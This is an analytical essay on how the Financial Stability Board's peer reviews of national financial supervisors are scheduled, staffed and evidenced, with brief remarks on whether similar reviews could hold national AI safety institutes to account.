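# Financial Stability Board peer reviews, and whether such reviews would discipline national AI safety institutes

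## What the Financial Stability Board is and why its members review one another

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body in Basel, Switzerland, in which finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators coordinate their policies. The Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of the world's largest economies, set it up in April 2009 in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Its members agree on common policies for banks, insurers, funds and markets, which each member is then supposed to carry out at home. Since 2010 the members have also examined one another's record in doing so, through a procedure called peer review. A small team of experts from several member authorities studies how another member regulates and supervises its financial sector, a committee of members debates the team's draft, and the FSB publishes the final report.

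### What a supervisor does, and why its failures travel

Financial regulators write rules, for example on how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. Supervisors check whether individual firms follow those rules and are financially sound. One authority often does both jobs.

Bank supervision starts before a bank opens. An annex to the FSB's *Framework for Strengthening Adherence to International Standards* (2010) reproduces some of the international principles for supervisors. The licensing authority looks at who owns the applicant, whether its directors and senior managers are fit for their posts, how it plans to make money and control its risks, and how much capital it will have. The authority must be able to refuse a licence. Once the bank is running, the supervisor collects regular reports and statistics and needs an independent way to verify them, using either its own on-site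 examiners or outside experts. It must also supervise the banking group as a whole, including its foreign business. The corresponding principles for securities markets call for comprehensive powers of inspection, investigation and enforcement.

Much of supervision is judgement, most of it exercised out of public view. Two supervisors with identical rulebooks can treat the same weak bank differently, depending on their staff, legal powers and willingness to confront a powerful firm. A country's laws therefore show only part of how well it supervises.

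The quality of that work matters to other countries because banks operate internationally. A bank active in ten countries has one home supervisor, responsible for the whole group, and nine host supervisors, who see mainly the local business and depend on the home supervisor for the rest. If the home supervisor misses a problem, the hosts are likely to learn of it late. Banks also lend to each other across borders, so a failure in one country causes losses in others. In the foreword to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), former FSB Chair Randal Quarles recalled how the collapse of a few large institutions in 2007–08 quickly disrupted economies worldwide. Credit contracted, trade and investment flows suffered, and governments and central banks intervened on a large scale, which raised public debt.

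Weak supervision also does harm without a crisis. Financial firms can move business to jurisdictions they expect to be lenient, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The lenient government gains business and jobs, while other countries carry part of the risk. Banks in stricter countries then press their own governments to relax the rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital rules for banks, told the G20 in 2020 that late implementation by some members puts unnecessary pressure on those that kept to the agreed dates. No country can do much about this alone, which is the basic case for common standards and for a way to check who follows them.

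The case has limits, because the FSB accepts that some divergence between countries is harmless and that measures to protect a domestic financial system can even reduce the spread of shocks across borders. It usually words its recommendations broadly enough to allow for national differences. A reviewer who finds that a member has departed from common practice must therefore still judge whether the departure is a weakness.

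### Members and committees

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, founded the FSB's smaller predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 on the recommendation of Hans Tietmeyer, then president of the German central bank (FSB, 2020). At their London summit on 2 April 2009, the G20 leaders replaced the Forum with the FSB and gave it a broader mandate. They endorsed the FSB's first Charter that September and, in June 2012, a revised Charter that is still the basis of its work.

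The June 2018 membership list annexed to the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) contains 24 countries and territories plus the European Union. These are the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, including Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong. Most send more than one authority. The United States sends three (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission), while Singapore sends only its Monetary Authority. The number of seats depends on the size of the economy, financial market activity and how the country organises its authorities. The other members are four international financial institutions, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and six international bodies of standard setters, regulators and central bankers, such as the Basel Committee.

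Three parts of the organisation matter for peer reviews:

- The Plenary is the FSB's sole decision-making body. Central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or people of similar rank, represent the members there. It decides by consensus and has to approve every peer review report.
- The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation (SCSI), here called the standards committee, runs the peer reviews and debates each draft. Its members normally come from among the Plenary's own representatives.
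- The Secretariat is the permanent staff, housed at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its staff support the review teams and lead the drafting of reports. Under the Charter they owe their duty entirely to the FSB and to no national authority.

Of those involved in a review, only the Secretariat is separate from the members. The officials who review a country's supervision are themselves supervisors, central bankers or ministry officials, whose own countries will also be reviewed. The authorities under review have colleagues in the Plenary that approves the report. This arrangement gives the reviewers knowledge of the work that few outsiders could match, but also reasons to be lenient.

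The FSB as a whole answers to the G20, mainly through published reports and letters. For example, the current Chair, Andrew Bailey (2026), wrote *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* before the ministers' October meeting in Bangkok.

### A commitment without legal force

The FSB's decisions do not legally bind its members. Under Article 23 of its Charter, the document is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB became an association under Swiss law in January 2013, which gave it its own legal personality but no power over its members. A member that ignores an agreed policy breaks a promise to its peers that no court will enforce.

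The Basel Committee's capital rules, known as Basel III, show the practical effect. The Committee completed them in 2017 and set January 2023 as the date for adopting the final part. The FSB reported that, as of October 2025, the United Kingdom planned to apply that part from the beginning of 2027 and the United States had not announced a new date. Both countries have been FSB members from the start. Quarles, who leads a review of the FSB's monitoring work that the G20 requested in 2025, wrote that the FSB fully respects the independence of jurisdictions in deciding when and how to act. It relies on the expectation that members will follow through on measures they all agreed to.

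The duty to undergo peer review has the same character. Under Article 6(1) of the FSB Charter, member jurisdictions commit to five things:

1. to pursue the maintenance of financial stability;
2. to keep the financial sector open and transparent;
3. to implement international financial standards;
4. to undergo periodic peer reviews, with public reports from the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), a broader assessment by the IMF and the World Bank, as part of the evidence;
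5. to take part in monitoring of how members implement agreed commitments, standards and policy recommendations.

The first four were already in the FSB's original Charter of September 2009, and the members added the fifth in 2012. Peer review has therefore been a condition of membership from the beginning, so a government cannot join, help set policy and then refuse to be reviewed. Yet the Charter contains no penalty for a member that delays. The Plenary decides who belongs to the FSB and could in theory exclude such a member, but excluding a large financial centre would defeat the organisation's purpose.

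The members set out what they expected from the reviews in the Framework of January 2010, which they adopted at a meeting in Basel. According to the FSB (2010) press release, they also noted at the meeting that financial conditions had strengthened and that governments were withdrawing or scaling back many of their emergency measures. The timing was probably deliberate, because commitments of this sort are easiest to obtain while the memory of a crisis is fresh. The FSB has since found that the reforms its members agreed soonest after the crisis generally have the best record of implementation.

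In the Framework, the FSB described its aim as a "race to the top", in which encouragement from peers leads every country to raise its standards. This encouragement was to take three forms. Members would lead by example by implementing the standards, undergoing an FSAP every five years and publishing the detailed results. They would also submit to peer reviews. Finally, the FSB would develop positive and negative measures to get all countries, including non-members, to cooperate and exchange information with foreign supervisors. One negative measure was to publish the names of jurisdictions that refused.

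This last element explains much of the first two. The FSB was about to press countries that were not members, and it could hardly do so credibly if its own members escaped scrutiny. Their record was mixed. A table in the Framework lists 20 of the then 24 member jurisdictions as having completed an initial FSAP, the standard international examination of a country's financial system. China, Indonesia and the United States, where the global financial crisis began, were still going through their first, and Argentina had suspended its own during its crisis of 2001. Nine members, including Germany, Japan and Singapore, had completed an FSAP but had not published the detailed assessment, which contains the grades.

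### What the reviews are for and how they proceed

The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews*, whose latest version dates from March 2017 (FSB, 2017), sets out the procedural rules and four objectives. Members should exchange information on their policies and receive feedback from peers. They should evaluate whether each jurisdiction keeps the Charter commitments on stability, openness and international standards. They should foster the race to the top. Finally, they should assess whether the standards achieve their intended results, although according to the Handbook the answer depends on the topic, the depth of the review and the time since implementation.

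These objectives are in tension. Officials who want useful advice from foreign colleagues have to admit to problems, and they will do so more freely if the admissions stay confidential. If they expect the evaluation to be published, they have good reason to present their record in its best light. The Handbook does not rank the two aims. The standards committee has to state which objectives apply in each review's terms of reference, the document that fixes the review's topics, benchmarks and timetable in advance.

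The FSB conducts two types of review. A country review covers one member and typically one or two topics, often to check what the authorities have done about earlier FSAP recommendations. The FSB's 2026 programme includes country reviews of China and Turkey, as Starling Insights reported. A thematic review covers one standard or policy across all members, and can also cover a subject that has no international standard yet. The first examined pay practices at financial firms, which had rewarded excessive risk-taking before the crisis. An FSAP is much larger than a country review. IMF and World Bank staff examine a country's whole financial system, including its current vulnerabilities, and the accompanying detailed assessments grade its compliance with international standards. FSB country reviewers do not assess the whole system or grade compliance; they report on progress and recommend improvements.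 The Handbook rules out grades on the ground that well-developed processes for awarding them already exist. Since members have committed to an FSAP every five years, the FSB schedules its country reviews for the years in between.

Both types of review go through the same five stages. The durations are those in the FSB Handbook.

| Stage | Main tasks | Official duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prioritisation | The standards committee selects countries and themes; the Plenary endorses the selection each year | Ongoing |
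| 2. Preparation | The committee settles topics and terms of reference; its chair picks the team; the team gathers information, mainly by questionnaire | 3–5 months |
| 3. Consultation | The team discusses the evidence with the authorities; the Secretariat leads the drafting of a preliminary report | 2–4 months |
| 4. Evaluation | The standards committee debates the draft; the Plenary approves the report; the FSB publishes it | 2–3 months |
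| 5. Follow-up | Members report on what they have done about the recommendations; the committee passes on wider lessons | Ongoing |

The three timed stages take seven to twelve months in total. Elsewhere in the Handbook, the FSB estimates six to nine months for a country review and nine to twelve for a thematic one. That is quick for an international procedure, and it is possible only because the scope is narrow and the teams are small. Such a short review describes conditions in a particular year. Any lasting influence must come from the fifth stage, which has no end date in the official timetable.

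Financial supervisors have thus had a way to check one another since 2010. Governments have more recently created national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. These institutes face a similar problem, because outsiders can read an institute's conclusions but have difficulty judging the work behind them. A model that one institute has tested badly may also be in use in dozens of other countries, which raises the question of who checks the institutes.

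## Choosing what to review and who reviews it

Much of what a review can find depends on choices the FSB makes before the reviewers start work. If the FSB reviews a country once in fifteen years, on a subject the country is known to handle well, even strict reviewers will find little.

### How countries and subjects come up for review

The standards committee keeps a rolling programme of reviews, which it can revise during the year as markets and policies change. Before deciding how many reviews to do, it has to consider how much staff time the members and the Secretariat can spare.

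Under the FSB Handbook, the committee gives priority to countries with known weaknesses in implementing the agreed reforms, and to countries with a major recent or forthcoming reform that would benefit from outside comment. It also considers the dates of FSAPs and other international examinations, and is to apply these criteria in a "flexible, non-mechanical manner". The Handbook contains no scoring system, fixed order or maximum interval between reviews of the same country. The committee can therefore defend almost any order, and an outsider who thinks it has passed over a country for too long cannot point to a broken rule.

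Subjects for thematic reviews come mainly from a list of priority areas that the FSB revisits each year. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, the list currently covers:

- the Basel III capital rules;
- measures for the largest financial institutions;
- pay at financial firms;
- over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties conclude directly and not on an exchange;
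- resolution, meaning the orderly winding down or restructuring of a failing bank by public authorities;
- finance outside the banking system.

A subject is ready for review once members have made enough progress in implementing it. The committee can also choose subjects where it knows of gaps. It gives some preference to standards that the FSB wrote itself or that span banking, insurance and securities, because no other single body is responsible for them. If one standard setter is responsible for the whole subject and has a comparable review procedure, that body does the review. For example, the Basel Committee examines how countries have adopted its capital rules.

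Unless the standards committee limits which countries take part, a thematic review also covers countries that have not had a review of their own for many years. It does not cover them in much depth, since the main text should not exceed about 25 pages, or roughly one page per jurisdiction. The committee expects to run one or two thematic reviews a year, but the FSB published six from the start of 2019 to October 2026, which is fewer than one a year. They covered resolution planning, identification codes for parties to financial transactions, corporate debt workouts, money market funds, crypto-assets and public backstops for failing banks.

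### How often a country's turn comes

The committee aims for about three country reviews a year. The FSB has 25 member jurisdictions if the European Union counts as one, so a full cycle at that rate takes a little over eight years.

The table below compiles the country reviews from *Peer Review Reports*, a running list on the FSB's website. "Macroprudential policy" means measures that protect the financial system as a whole rather than single firms. The last column gives the difference between the calendar years of the first and second reviews or, where no second review has taken place or is planned, the number of years from the first review to 2026.

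| Jurisdiction | First review | Second review | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2010: follow-up to FSAP | 2020: over-the-counter derivatives | 10 |
| Italy | 2011: follow-up to FSAP | 2024: bad loans at banks | 13 |
| Spain | 2011: follow-up to FSAP | 2025: cyber resilience | 14 |
| Australia | 2011: follow-up to FSAP | None | 15 so far |
| Switzerland | 2012: follow-up to FSAP | 2024: rules for banks that are too big to fail | 12 |
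| Canada | 2012: follow-up to FSAP | None | 14 so far |
| South Africa | 2013: regulatory structure; over-the-counter derivatives | 2020: bank resolution and deposit insurance | 7 |
| United States | 2013: oversight of systemic risk; market infrastructure; insurance supervision | None | 13 so far |
| United Kingdom | 2013: macroprudential policy; supervision of firms; clearing houses | 2021: pay at financial firms | 8 |
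| Indonesia | 2014: regulatory structure; crisis management | 2021: over-the-counter derivatives | 7 |
| Germany | 2014: macroprudential policy; supervision of firms | 2020: macroprudential policy | 6 |
| Netherlands | 2014: macroprudential policy; bank resolution | 2025: cyber resilience | 11 |
| Russia | 2015: macroprudential policy; bank resolution | None | 11 so far |
| China | 2015: macroprudential policy; credit from non-banks | In the 2026 programme | 11 |
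| Saudi Arabia | 2015: macroprudential policy; bank resolution; deposit insurance | None | 11 so far |
| Turkey | 2015: macroprudential policy; bank resolution | In the 2026 programme | 11 |
| India | 2016: macroprudential policy; finance companies | None | 10 so far |
| Japan | 2016: macroprudential policy; resolution | None | 10 so far |
| Brazil | 2017: trade reporting; investment funds | 2024: follow-up on investment funds | 7 |
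| France | 2017: macroprudential policy; public disclosure of data | 2024: crypto-assets | 7 |
| Argentina | 2017: macroprudential policy; resolution | None | 9 so far |
| South Korea | 2017: resolution; non-bank deposit-takers | None | 9 so far |
| Singapore | 2018: macroprudential policy; resolution | None | 8 so far |
| Hong Kong | 2018: over-the-counter derivatives; resolution | None | 8 so far |

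The first round kept to the target, with the FSB reviewing 24 countries and territories in about seven and a half years, or slightly more than three a year. The FSB planned to begin a second round in late 2018, at around three reviews a year, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Peer Review Of Hong Kong Completes First Round Of Country Reviews* (2018), a reprint of an FSB press release. But from 2019 to 2025 the FSB published only 11 country reviews, or 1.6 a year. At that rate it needs about 16 years to review 25 jurisdictions, nearly twice the intended time. Counting from the round's first report in March 2020 gives a higher rate of 1.9 reviews a year and an interval of 13 years.

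The delay built up in two long gaps. No country report appeared between February 2018 and March 2020, or between April 2021 and January 2024. Preparation for the new round may explain most of the first gap, and the pandemic probably contributed to the second. But even after the second gap, the FSB averaged only about three reports a year across 2024 and 2025. In its 2026 work programme, the FSB (2026) scheduled the report on Turkey for November and gave no date for the one on China.

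Eleven of the 24 have had no second review and are not in the 2026 programme. They include Japan, Canada, India and the United States, which the FSB last reviewed in 2013. Known weaknesses are supposed to move a country up the list. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 drew attention to weaknesses in American bank supervision, but three and a half years later the United States has still not had a second review. The FSB has applied this criterion elsewhere, for example when it reviewed Switzerland after Credit Suisse collapsed.

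The European Union does not appear in the lists, although the Handbook provides for a review of it as a single jurisdiction. The omission matters because the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, so a review of a national authority there deals mainly with the supervision of smaller banks.

The second round has also made countries harder to compare. Twelve of the 18 reviews from 2013 to 2018 covered macroprudential policy, and many also covered resolution, as the FSB list for 2017 and 2018 shows. A reader could compare Argentina with Singapore, for example, because their reports covered the same subjects. Since 2020 only derivatives and cyber resilience have been reviewed in more than one country, each in two. Peer pressure works partly through comparison, which is difficult when no other country has been reviewed on the same subject.

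### Who shapes the topic

In choosing topics for a country review, the committee gives priority to reforms agreed by the G20 and the FSB, provided that there are known gaps and no other process monitors them adequately. It can also choose important FSAP recommendations, or a question outside the FSAP that is topical for both the country and the wider membership. The country agrees to topics outside the FSAP in advance "as necessary".

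The choice then takes shape in the terms of reference. The Secretariat writes the first draft, which sets out several possible topics. It consults the country's authorities in order to agree on the scope, and IMF staff in order to avoid duplicating their work. The standards committee discusses the draft, selects the topics and approves the final version. By then the document has to contain:

- the country's record on the agreed reforms and the main findings of its latest FSAP;
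- the topics and the reasons for choosing them;
- the international standards, and any existing evaluation criteria, against which the team will measure progress;
- the timetable.

The country has no formal veto, but it helps define its own review before the committee sees a draft, and it may also have a seat on the committee. The Secretariat depends on the country's authorities for answers and access, so it has little reason to insist on a topic they dislike. It is hard to tell how often such topics are left out. The FSB's lists include summary terms of reference for thematic reviews but not for country reviews, so outsiders cannot see which topics were considered and dropped.

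Thematic reviews are more open in this respect. In February 2026 the FSB published the summary terms of reference for its *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026), which covers public funds that can lend to a bank in resolution as a last resort. The FSB named two of its policy documents as the benchmark and listed the questions for the team, such as how each arrangement limits losses to taxpayers. It invited public comments until 31 March and promised the report for October. Anyone could then check the finished review against the terms of reference.

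Some evidence suggests that countries also influence the timing. In the forewords to the reviews of France, Spain and the Netherlands, the FSB wrote that each country had "volunteered to undergo a peer review", and its press release on the Netherlands also uses the word "volunteered". This is odd wording, because undergoing peer review is a duty of membership. It may be only a courtesy, since the sentence is almost identical each time. If it is literally true, the long waits in the table could simply mean that those countries have not volunteered.

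A country that can influence both the timing and topic of its review will be tempted to propose a topic on which it expects to do well. The clearest case is the FSB's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025), which credited Dutch authorities with several "market-leading practices" in cyber resilience. One was a framework, since adopted in Spain and elsewhere, under which friendly hackers test a bank's defences by imitating real attackers. On the day the review was published, the Dutch central bank, DNB (2025), announced that the FSB had commended the Dutch approach, and added that it had also made three recommendations.

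The Dutch review was still useful for spreading good practice, which is one purpose of peer review, because other countries can learn from a leader. But a topic on which the Netherlands is already strong is a poor choice for finding out where Dutch supervision is weak, and it also makes any later count of recommendations carried out look better. Other countries have had less comfortable topics. Italy's second review, for example, dealt with the bad loans that had burdened its banks for years.

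### How narrow a topic is

The FSB's *Peer Review of France* (2024) covers the regulation of crypto-assets, a small part of one of Europe's largest financial systems. At the time, 107 companies had registered as crypto-asset service providers in France, and two of them had 91 per cent of the customers. The French authorities considered this market's direct links to traditional finance limited.

The terms of the review narrowed the subject further, to financial stability. They left out consumer protection, market integrity and money laundering, among other risks, even though the French law under review, passed in 2019, was aimed largely at money laundering. The reviewers also identified three gaps in the French rules, including unreliable data and the lack of specific rules for stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, but made no recommendations on them because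 they expected a new EU regulation to close them. They gave advice only on handling the transition to that regulation, speeding up enforcement and cooperating with foreign authorities. This advice may have been useful to French officials, but other readers will learn almost nothing from the review about how well France supervises its banks.

Spain's two reviews show how the scope has changed. In 2011 the FSB examined how Spain had responded to its 2006 FSAP's recommendations on regulation, supervision and market infrastructure. The FSB's *Peer Review of Spain* (2025) dealt only with the financial sector's ability to withstand cyber attacks and similar failures. Within that field the reviewers could be specific. For example, they found that firms had to report an incident to each authority separately, and they suggested a single national channel. An annex lists Spain's progress on other international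 reforms, but under the Handbook the authorities fill in this table themselves and the reviewers do not evaluate it.

Narrow topics make sense for small teams, because four people working part-time can understand how a country handles cyber incidents but could not assess its whole system of bank supervision. However, if a country has only one topic examined every 16 years, the FSB's country reviews will never cover most of what its supervisors do.

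### Who the reviewers are

Once the committee has selected the topics, the Secretariat asks all members to nominate experts and describes the skills it needs. The chair of the standards committee then picks the team, and has to consider the nominees' expertise, independence of judgement and ability to deliver good work on time, as well as regional balance. The chair can choose only from the nominees, so the quality of the team depends heavily on whom the authorities are willing to lend.

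The team leader must be a member of the Plenary or hold a comparable rank. For example, Arthur Yuen, deputy chief executive of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, chaired the team for the FSB thematic review of crypto-assets in 2025. The leader conducts the policy discussions with the authorities and presents the draft to the standards committee. The country under review also appoints a senior official, from the Plenary if possible, as the leader's counterpart. Rank matters because a junior specialist would find it hard to tell that official that their agency had neglected its work.

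Jane Magill of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority chaired the four-person team for the 2025 FSB review of Spain. The other members were Tarun Singh from the Indian central bank, Cevdet İlker Kocatepe from Turkey's banking regulator and Antoine Lhuissier from the French central bank. Another official from the Australian authority and three members of the Secretariat supported them. The same eight people also produced the Dutch review, which the FSB published three days later. Sharing a team saves work and makes the two reports comparable, but it also leads to similar advice. The team recommended to both countries, in nearly the same words, that they analyse which outside technology suppliers are critical to their financial sector. The foreword of the published Dutch report still contains a pair of editor's square brackets, a small sign that few people had time to read it closely.

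### What a review costs in labour

The FSB based its estimates of working time on feedback from earlier teams. They allow a rough calculation of the total.

| | Country review | Thematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Team members, including the leader | 3–5 | 7–8 |
| Full-time weeks per member | 5–6 | 6–8 |
| Total person-weeks | 15–30 | 42–64 |
| Period over which the work is spread | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |

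If an official works 44 weeks a year, a country review takes between a third and two-thirds of one person's working year, and a thematic review takes about one to one and a half working years. These figures are averages and leave out travel, administration, the Secretariat's own work and the time other members spend reading drafts. In a country review, each expert spends between an eighth and a quarter of their time on the task for some months, while still doing a full-time job at home.

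This is thin staffing for a judgement on a national authority. It also demands little of members' staff time, which makes the slow pace of the second round harder to excuse. Three country reviews a year require 45 to 90 person-weeks from the experts, equivalent to one or two full-time officials for the entire membership. A full cycle of 25 reviews with four reviewers each needs 100 placements, so each jurisdiction would have to lend one person about every two years. A shortage of experts in a specialised field can still delay a particular review, but delays across the programme are more likely to come from the Secretariat's limited capacity, the committee's crowded agenda and members' reluctance to be reviewed.

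The experts' home authorities pay for all of this, including travel, because the FSB has no independent source of funding. One clear advantage is that the country under review does not pay its reviewers. The arrangement could favour rich authorities with staff to spare, but the recent teams do not show this pattern. India supplied an expert for both the French review and the joint Spanish and Dutch one, and Turkey and Saudi Arabia supplied one each.

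Outside consultants could relieve the shortage of staff. The standards committee allows them in some thematic reviews but has agreed that they are generally unsuitable for country reviews. The Handbook doesn't explain why. One reason may be confidentiality, and another is probably that a central bank would take criticism less seriously from a hired consultant than from a fellow supervisor.

### Expertise and reciprocity

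The argument for using peers is their experience. Someone who has inspected banks will notice when an answer is evasive or when an impressive written procedure is not followed in practice. Officials also find it harder to dismiss criticism from a person who faces the same constraints. Peer reviewers take what they learn back to their own authorities, which a consultant would not do.

The drawback is that reviewers come from countries that are themselves reviewed. Turkey's banking regulator had an expert on the team that examined Spain and the Netherlands in 2025, and Turkey's own review was due the following year. The Bank of Italy supplied a reviewer for France in the same year that the FSB published its report on Italy. Nothing suggests that any of these experts held back. But a reviewer in this position knows that a harsh report sets a precedent, and that officials from the country under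 review may soon be judging the reviewer's own employer.

The Handbook's main safeguard against this is the principle that team members must make a technical and objective assessment and not prejudge the outcome based on their own institution's policies. No rule requires experts to step aside if their own country is due to be reviewed next or is closely connected to the country under review. The French member of the team for Spain and the Netherlands came from a central bank, and France shares a currency, a banking supervisor and most financial legislation with both countries. That made him well qualified to judge how they apply EU law, but less of an outsider than the Australian chair.

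It is uncertain how much reciprocity matters, because the FSB publishes only final reports and outsiders cannot compare them with the experts' first drafts. The danger is limited because teams mix several regions, so two countries cannot easily trade favours, and because reviews are ten years or more apart, so a reviewer will rarely face the same individuals in reversed roles. But the reviewers' employers meet in FSB committees all year and need one another's cooperation on other matters, so the pressure to be considerate is more likely to come from these continuing relationships than from fear of a particular future review. A stricter rule on who may join a team would do little to reduce this pressure.

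### Whether the 2017 rules still apply

The FSB published the Handbook in February 2012 and revised it in 2014, 2015 and 2017. No later version is on public record. The November 2025 reports on Spain and the Netherlands still cite the 2017 text, and the February 2026 terms of reference for the review of public backstops also refer to the Handbook.

The Handbook rules out grades, but the report of that review, published on 9 October 2026, contains them. According to *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, the FSB rated mainland China "materially non-compliant" overall. Of the 19 jurisdictions assessed, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong complied fully. Wood (2026) notes in the introduction to *Q&A*, an interview with the FSB's secretary general, that the European Union also received a failing grade.

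Either the standards committee made an exception for this review or it no longer regards the ban on grades as binding. The strategic review led by Randal Quarles may clarify which. When the FSB announced the strategic review in June 2025, it said the final report, expected in 2026, would assess the FSB's tools and processes for monitoring implementation and recommend any changes.

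## What evidence the reviewers can see

Most of what an FSB review team reads comes from the authorities it is reviewing, because the team cannot demand documents or visit unannounced. Members under review agree to cooperate promptly and to make relevant documents available "as necessary", but the Handbook contains no sanction for an incomplete answer.

### The questionnaire and supporting documents

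Under the FSB Handbook, answers to a questionnaire are the reviewers' primary source of information. The Secretariat drafts the questions with the team, the standards committee approves them, and the authorities have two months to reply. Much of the questionnaire for a country review is standard. It covers the regulatory framework, the financial system, the response to earlier FSAP and peer review recommendations, and the topics in the terms of reference. Thematic questionnaires are more detailed because the team has to compare answers from about 25 jurisdictions. In some thematic reviews, firms also receive a questionnaire.

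A questionnaire is an efficient way to learn how a system is supposed to work. An official can explain in two pages what a foreign expert would need weeks to work out from statutes. But the same official decides what to leave out, and colleagues usually check the draft before it goes to the FSB. When the FSB reviewed the supervision of the largest financial institutions, it asked each country for a single consolidated response. If a central bank and a supervisor disagree about which of them should have acted on a problem, their disagreement is unlikely to appear in a response they both approved.

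The team can ask for supporting material, such as data, laws, regulations, supervisory guidance and self-assessments. In a country review, the authorities should also provide any unpublished detailed FSAP assessments and technical notes. A law is better evidence than a self-assessment because reviewers can read it directly instead of relying on the authorities' own account, as they do with questionnaire answers.

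The weakest material is in the self-reported annex on other international reforms. In the FSB's *Peer Review of Germany* (2020), for example, one table covers 21 areas of reform outside the FSB's priority list, including effective supervision, market integrity and the consistent application of accounting standards. Germany had reported all 21 as complete. According to the notes beneath the table, the FSB had not verified the answers, and "complete" does not mean that no further work is necessary. A reader who sees only the table could easily mistake it for the reviewers' verdict.

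### IMF staff, the public and the visit

For a second opinion, the team consults the IMF and World Bank staff who carried out the last FSAP, or the IMF staff who follow the country. This is probably the team's best independent check, because the FSAP assessors have examined the whole system and do not work for the authorities. But their knowledge becomes dated. Germany's 2011 and 2016 FSAPs were three and four years old, respectively, when the FSB published its two reviews of the country.

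The team may also use market information, academic work and assessments by other international bodies. In thematic reviews, the FSB invites public comment on its website, and the team can consult industry associations and consumer groups. The Handbook does not require the FSB to invite comment for country reviews, where the team decides what outreach to do. Public comment is also biased toward industry, because a bank that has to pay to comply with a rule has more reason to write to the FSB than a depositor who benefits from it.

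Country reviews include a visit, which the Handbook describes as "brief". The team meets the authorities and, if the jurisdiction agrees, firms active in the market. Firms can describe how often inspectors come, what they ask and whether they follow up. But firms may also flatter a supervisor because it will continue to oversee them, or complain about one that is only doing its job, so a team would need to hear from several. The Handbook does not specify who selects the firms. If the supervisor does, the team is unlikely to meet the most informative ones.

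### How confidential data travel

Much of the evidence about supervision is confidential, and for good reason. News that a supervisor doubts a bank's solvency can cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring about the failure that the supervisor was trying to prevent. The Handbook therefore sets out a restricted route for data on individual firms:

1. The national authority, not the review team, collects the data from the firm.
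2. The authority checks whether national law allows it to share them. In some countries it must first obtain the firm's consent.
3. It sends the data to the FSB, with the firm's name only if the review cannot achieve its purpose without it.
4. Team members and designated Secretariat staff may see the data under a confidentiality agreement, which continues to bind them after the review.

The FSB adapts the agreement to each review. Some securities regulators may want extra wording on whether anyone could use the information for enforcement or obtain it through a legal demand.

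This route protects firms, but it also lets the authority under review control what information leaves the country. The consent rule could be a particular obstacle, because neither a firm that was supervised too leniently nor its supervisor has any reason to let foreign officials study the case. Reviewers of a national AI safety institute would have similar trouble getting access to companies' unreleased models and test results.

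The restriction also weakens the later debate in the standards committee. Members who are not on the review team cannot see the confidential material, so they have to take the team's word for any conclusion based on it.

### What a team asks for: public backstop funding

In the terms of reference for its 2026 review of public backstop funding for banks in resolution, the FSB again named a questionnaire as the primary source of evidence. The team was to find out what progress each member had made and whether its arrangement was adequate in its legal establishment, design and operational readiness.

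The first two suit a questionnaire. A finance ministry can send the statute that allows it to lend, state the limits and explain how it would recover losses from the banking industry. Readiness is harder to judge from written answers. Authorities usually have a weekend to deal with a failing bank, and a ministry that believes it can deliver the money by Monday may never have tested this. Records of a crisis exercise would be better evidence than a description of the procedure, but the published terms do not mention them.

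The terms also left out several related matters, such as the banks' own sources of cash and the quality of the plans for winding the banks down, mainly because other FSB work covers them. A good result in this review is therefore weak evidence that a country could handle the failure of a large bank.

The FSB asked financial firms, academics and others how credible the national arrangements were and what experience they had of funding a bank in resolution. It promised to publish their submissions unless they asked it not to. The Handbook contains no such promise for the governments' answers, so outsiders may be able to read a banking association's comments but not the official replies, which were the main evidence.

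### Rules, capacity and conduct

A reviewer might check a supervisor's rules, capacity or conduct. Rules are the laws and standards that determine what the supervisor may and must do. Capacity means its staff, skills, budget and written procedures. Conduct is how it handled actual cases: what it knew about a firm, when it knew it, who made the decision and what happened next.

| | Typical question | Best evidence | Reach of FSB reviewers |
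|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | May the supervisor order a bank to raise more capital? | Laws, regulations, guidance | Good |
| Capacity | Does it have enough inspectors who understand credit risk? | Staff figures, inspection plans, manuals, interviews | Fair, but dependent on the authorities' figures |
| Conduct | When this bank ran short of capital, what did the supervisor do, and how soon? | Case files, internal messages, minutes, interviews with the firm | Poor |

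A supervisor that does well on one level may not do well on the next. Even with strong powers and enough staff, it can hesitate to act because the firm is popular with the government or because nobody wants to be the first to raise the alarm.

The Handbook does not bar a team from requesting a case file, and its confidentiality rules explicitly cover information from supervisors as well as firms. But the authority can decline, national law may forbid it to share the file, and an expert with five or six weeks for the entire review has little time to read one. In practice, teams tend to assess an authority's capacity without examining how it handled individual cases, as in the German reviews.

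### What the FSB examined in Germany

The FSB's *Peer Review of Germany* (2014) came closer than most to the daily work of supervision. Its two topics were macroprudential policy and the supervision of individual banks and insurers. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, oversees both banks and insurers, and shares the work on banks with the Bundesbank, the central bank. The five experts worked from questionnaire answers and from what the foreword calls dialogue with the authorities.

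They produced some useful findings on capacity. On-site inspections of banks had risen from 283 in 2011 to 330 in 2013, but the authorities rarely examined the quality of a bank's loans directly and typically commissioned external auditors to do it. A hundred insurers, including six whose failure would have had a high impact on the market, had not had an on-site inspection in ten years. The team recommended more expertise in credit risk and more inspections of insurers.

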